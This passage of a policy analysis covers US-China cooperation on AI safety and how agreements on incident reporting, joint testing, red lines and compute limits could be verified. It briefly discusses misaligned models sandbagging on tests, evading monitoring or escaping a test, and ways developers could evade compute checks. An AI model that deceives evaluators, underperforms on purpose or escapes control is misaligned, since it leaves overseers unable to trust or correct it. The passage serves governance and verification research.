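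Lu's explanation is that Chinese leaders could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, but now need to address shared fears if they want to lead internationally. Arcesati is more cautious, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think the speech shows that Chinese leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way foreign safety researchers do. But she notes that Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which could mean that he sees flaws in the models themselves as well as in how people use them.

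WAICO can be seen as a service to poorer countries. Most of them cannot afford the best American models, and they had little influence on the institutions that rich countries built. At the same conference, two Chinese agencies released documents aimed at these countries. The state planning commission promised scientific "public goods" for the Global South, and the internet regulator's initiative on AI agents has a section on respecting different models of governance. Johanna Costigan says that officials in Washington will dismiss such language, but that Beijing isn't trying to reach them.

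Kendra Schaefer sees WAICO as China's bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance, a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies, and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. She says China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been very successful. She considers this offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is gaining ground.

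Both can be true, since useful help can also create dependence. WAICO's handling of standards would show which description fits better. The Action Plan wants countries to set standards through established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where American companies also have influence. If WAICO feeds proposals into those bodies, it will look more like a service. If it starts to issue its own standards that members must adopt, Schaefer will have been right. Costigan offers a harder test in Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and the languages of its ethnic minorities to depend less on Chinese models. Xi said AI should not erode this kind of cultural diversity, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

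WAICO's three aims give it no power to test models, set limits on them or inspect developers. On frontier safety it is so far a forum for discussion, like the Dialogue in Geneva, and the United States is not part of WAICO.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In 2026, China chaired APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States. Its members approved a statement on AI at a forum in Chengdu on 24 July. APEC (2026) encourages development that "prioritizes security" and asks members to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance". This was the first time the United States and China had accepted the same sentence about open models, but the members did not define strong assurance, and the statement is mostly about growth, skills and trade.

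In the innovation passage of their Shenzhen Outlook of 19 November, APEC leaders encouraged members to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse" of technology (APEC, 2026). The passage does not mention loss of control or dangerous capabilities, and the leaders reaffirmed that their cooperation is voluntary and non-binding. Two days before the leaders finished their meeting in Shenzhen, the Chinese official who chaired the preparations said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), but the Outlook contains little sign of it.

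In July the members wrote about "AI" throughout, but in November the leaders wrote about "digital and emerging technologies", and in their passage on innovation "AI" appears only in the name of an earlier initiative. They may have chosen the vaguer wording to avoid deciding between China's "AI" and Washington's "super intelligence", although the same wording appeared in APEC documents before the dispute began.

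Trump told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements, which needed careful management. Accounts of his next sentence differ by one word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same words and credits them to the White House press pool. But *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, quotes him as opposing "globalist" regulation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also takes him to mean global rules.

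In both versions of the quote, Trump said he would not allow international rules that control AI. The versions differ on whether he used the word "globalist" or "robust". If he opposes only "globalist" rules, he could still accept American ones, but if he opposes anything "robust", he has also ruled out the mandatory testing that Amodei wants in the United States. "Globalist" may be the correct word, since it suits a speech to foreign leaders better and a reporter in a noisy room could have misheard it, but this is a guess.

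Xi met Trump later that day. He said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had used nearly the same words to launch his governance initiative in 2023. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it mentions no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. The two presidents' most concrete agreement on AI was still the incident channel from September.

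Xi spoke about human control to Trump, but not in the remarks to the full group of leaders that IANS reports. In those, he had called AI an engine of growth, urged members to let data flow more freely across borders and promised $20 million for APEC cooperation. He may have judged that safety is a matter for the two countries that build frontier models, and that the other members mainly want to use them. That would be sensible, but it fits badly with Beijing's position that the UN should lead in governing AI.

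## What further cooperation is proposed, and could it be checked?

Under the least demanding proposals, the United States and China would compare definitions, incident reports and test methods, which they could do without inspecting each other. Red lines and limits on training could reduce the danger more, but someone would have to check what developers do inside their data centres. An inspector could find a large data centre from outside but could not tell how much of its computing went into one model.

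| Proposal | What each side must reveal | What it could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and incident reports | Its definitions, and the accidents it reports | Accidents that expose a weakness |
| Exchange of test methods | How it sets up and scores tests | Its results and its best attacks |
| Parallel testing | Its results for models both sides can run | Stronger models it has not released |
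| Joint exercises | Who responds to an incident, and how fast | Real vulnerabilities and secret procedures |
| Red lines on named capabilities | Whether its models pass agreed tests | Undeclared models and faked weakness |
| Limits on training | Where its chips are and what they compute | Undeclared chips and mislabelled work |

### Shared terms and incident reports

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 12 rounds of unofficial, foundation-funded talks since October 2019, according to China Focus. In August 2024 they published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. The two governments could use something similar to settle what they mean by "super intelligence" or an "incident". But there is no channel for bringing the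 glossary into the work of NIST or TC260, and China Focus proposes liaison staff to provide one.

The same essay describes a meeting at Fudan University on 10 March 2026, where researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI and discussed international coordination. The meeting shows that contacts continued while official talks were frozen, but it isn't evidence of any agreement.

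Incident reports need common terms because existing rules classify incidents differently. Zhang and colleagues note that California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In China, TC260's guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A shared form could record what happened, which system was involved and how bad the harm was, without either country changing its deadlines.

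The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends such a form, and also wants countries to share near misses. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge helped lead the work, and contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax as well as foreign institutions. The report uses public information to assess 24 countries' preparations as of 31 August. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring signs of risk, but fewer than 30 per cent had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises, and only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Many governments could therefore notice a danger but have no regular way to warn other countries. A country that keeps its arrangements confidential may be better prepared than this method suggests.

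Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. This would be a modest way to start operating the incident channel agreed in September, and the contacts could develop fuller procedures later.

### Exchanging methods, then testing in parallel

Singer thinks the two governments should first discuss how to test models for extreme risks, for example by comparing how they organise red teams. He thinks they should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, or specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He also wants the US government to consult American developers, who know which details would reveal trade secrets, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests.

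Such an exchange could go better than the Geneva talks, partly because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the tests' results similar to his company's.

Xiao also favours exchanges on testing and wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and suggests meeting online or in third countries so that they could disagree openly without risking future visas.

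Singapore already provides such a place. More than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on research priorities there in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The participants met again in May 2026, days after Trump left Beijing, and updated those priorities in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Contributors included staff from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and CAICT, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all writing as individuals. They consider research on managing risks a matter of mutual interest, at least where it does not involve sensitive intellectual property.

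The 2025 list covered assessing risks, building safer models and controlling them after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because prevention alone had not been enough. Their priorities for open-weight models include retraining a model for harmful purposes before its release to see the worst that someone who downloads it could do. A Chinese and an American laboratory could agree on how to run that test without exchanging models.

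Parallel testing goes further because each side also shares its results. Open-weight models are the obvious place to start. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could both download GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, run the same hacking test and work out why their scores differed. The network of AI safety institutes already does this without China. The exercise would improve the tests, but neither side would learn anything about the other's secret models, so it wouldn't show how capable the most advanced models are.

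### Joint exercises

Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises, according to Concordia AI. In such exercises, officials respond to an invented emergency, such as an AI agent that has escaped from a test and reached a foreign hospital. In a parallel version, each government would work through the same scenario at home and then tell the other how long it took to find the right official, confirm the facts and send a warning.

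The World Internet Conference report points to public health as a model. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, a multinational exercise that tested how countries share information and mobilise staff during an outbreak. A similar exercise for AI could expose practical gaps in the incident channel before a real accident happens. It could not show that a government would be honest about a real accident, because disclosing a simulated one causes no embarrassment.

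### Red lines on named capabilities

The best-known unofficial proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists set out five red lines for AI systems in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. One forbids systems from helping to develop weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists others, which forbid systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously, seeking power and deceiving their developers.

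The scientists added an enforcement method in Venice later that year. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a model will not cross a red line. An international body could eventually set standards and check how each country applies them, and countries could deny market access to those that don't comply. Losing market access would be a weak threat between the United States and China alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic already don't offer their models in China. It would be a stronger threat if the countries where both American and Chinese companies sell AI took part.

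The next meeting in the series was in Shanghai in July 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also attended. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the meeting dealt with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This makes red lines harder to check because a misaligned model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The Singapore contributors call for tests that still work when that happens.

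A developer can cheat more simply by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors could guard against this with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from all the model's parameters. Changing even one parameter changes the code. The developer would give inspectors the fingerprint of the model they tested, and they could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Neither code would reveal the parameters. A match would show that the two models are the same, but not that the company has no stronger model elsewhere.

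Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for such methods in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong also proposes records that expose any tampering and show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography can let outsiders confirm such facts without seeing the model's parameters or data. Dong treats this as an incomplete solution. Models change quickly and may behave differently when tested, so the checks would have to be continuous and both sides would have to design them.

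Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would start with an existing red line, the 2024 understanding on human control over nuclear weapons. He wants to extend it to Britain, France and Russia and work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. According to Concordia AI, he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. His proposal is modest in scope but would be very hard to verify, because no nuclear power is likely to let another examine its command software.

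Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that neither government should engage in, and agreed categories of protected infrastructure. A list might rule out attacks on power grids, for example. These lists would restrict conduct rather than capabilities, so an attack could reveal a breach, although victims often struggle to prove who was responsible.

### What an inspector could see of a training run

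A limit on training would usually set a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Suppose two governments agree that no developer may use more than 10²⁶ to train one model. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak. The run would then take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds}$$

A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. The assumed speed is realistic, because the chips used for DeepSeek's V3 averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, by the estimates given earlier.

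An inspector would have three kinds of outside evidence:

- **Power.** If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the run needs 140 megawatts for a month. The electricity company would certainly notice. But a data centre that answers users' questions also draws a lot of power. Training usually makes a steadier demand, which a developer could imitate by giving idle chips meaningless work.
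- **Buildings.** Satellites can see construction, cooling equipment and power lines. They can't see whether the chips inside are training a model or running one.
- **Chip records.** Sales records could show where 100,000 chips went, unless someone resold or smuggled them. The suspected diversion of Nvidia chips through Megaspeed shows how such records can fail.

Together, these would make it hard to hide a site with 100,000 chips, but they would give only an upper limit on what it could have computed. Huawei's site at Horinger, for example, could complete the run in about 36 days if all its chips worked on it at this efficiency, but an outsider would not know whether they had. A developer could also complete the run with 10,000 chips in 290 days, which would need only 14 megawatts.

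Counting the operations therefore requires records from inside. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work for companies that agree to slow down:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person or agent responsible, and the model or data involved.
2. It sorts the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that do not, such as serving customers.
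3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks them.

In their illustration, a company that slows down cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities from about two-thirds to a fifth. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, perhaps by renting chips elsewhere or relabelling its research. With stronger auditing, they think the error could stay at around 6 per cent even against such a company. At a site the size of Horinger, 6 per cent is nearly 4,900 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in two months.

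How easily a company could relabel capabilities work as something else depends partly on how capabilities work is defined. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that counting all of a company's work would be simple and hard to evade, but would also restrict safety research and public access. They propose a narrower definition that still counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. American and Chinese auditors would have to agree on those cases while each suspected the other of favouring its own companies.

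### Frontier models that stay below the line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without breaking the imagined agreement's limit.

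IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models and left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the recommendation does not simply serve the company's interests.

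The lower limit is harder to police. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 10,000 chips 29 days, or 3,200 chips three months. Those 3,200 chips would draw about 4.5 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres can supply. Inspectors would therefore have far more sites to watch, and the number would keep growing as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated for training costs in 2025, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years.

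On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov objected that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the most dangerous abilities still require very large runs, monitoring those runs remains useful. Nesov's reading is consistent with what Anthropic disclosed, but it becomes less reassuring as better methods reduce the computing power needed.

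OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different measure in November: pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Developers would agree on a series of loss limits, and none would go beyond a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's own figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

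Loss reflects better methods, unlike a count of operations, but it does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the stage that made R1 a reasoning model. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may have its own safety risks.

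Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model with measures of its ability to evade monitoring and of the share of AI research that AI does. Independent evaluators working inside the company would check these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a first set of figures. These measures are closer to the danger than a count of operations. They are also much harder to use between rivals, because rivals can find a data centre by satellite but only someone inside a lab can see how much research its agents are doing.

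### The objections

The risk that the other side will cheat is a serious objection to limits on training. In the earlier game with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, a government gained 10 points by racing while the other held back. To deter it, the penalty would have to be more than 20 points if inspectors had an even chance of catching it, and more than 100 if they had one chance in ten. Dong replies that Cold War arms control worked without trust because satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections made cheating harder. But Dong concedes that this record offers only limited guidance for AI, and a missile silo is easier to count than a training run. The objection is much weaker against an exchange of test methods, since a government that keeps its best method to itself gains little from the other's restraint.

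**One objection is that talks will leak security weaknesses.** A detailed incident report can show an attacker how to repeat the incident, and a good test of hacking ability is partly a guide to hacking. Singer proposes sharing the structure of a test without its most dangerous contents. The two sides could also withhold technical details until the affected company has fixed the flaw, though the first warning would then be less useful to other users of the same software.

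One objection to cooperation is that it will legitimise a rival. Some Western researchers worry that Chinese co-authors may be repeating the state's position, since several Chinese AI safety bodies have close government ties. China Focus argues that Washington should treat unofficial talks as a source of intelligence about Chinese thinking, not as a concession. Dong, like Cai Cuihong, objects to standards that Americans write alone. Tests that both sides design would partly answer both complaints. Singer would limit the political risk by rejecting both a grand bargain and any relaxation of chip controls in return for safety promises.

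An agreement would probably constrain the United States more than China, because American companies face courts, journalists and employees who speak out, so a secret breach there would probably come to light sooner. Equal inspection rights would reduce China's advantage, but neither government has offered them. China's models are easier to inspect, however, because many of its best are open, while the leading American ones are closed. If Washington wants inspectors in Chinese data centres, Beijing could reasonably ask for access to the closed American models in return.
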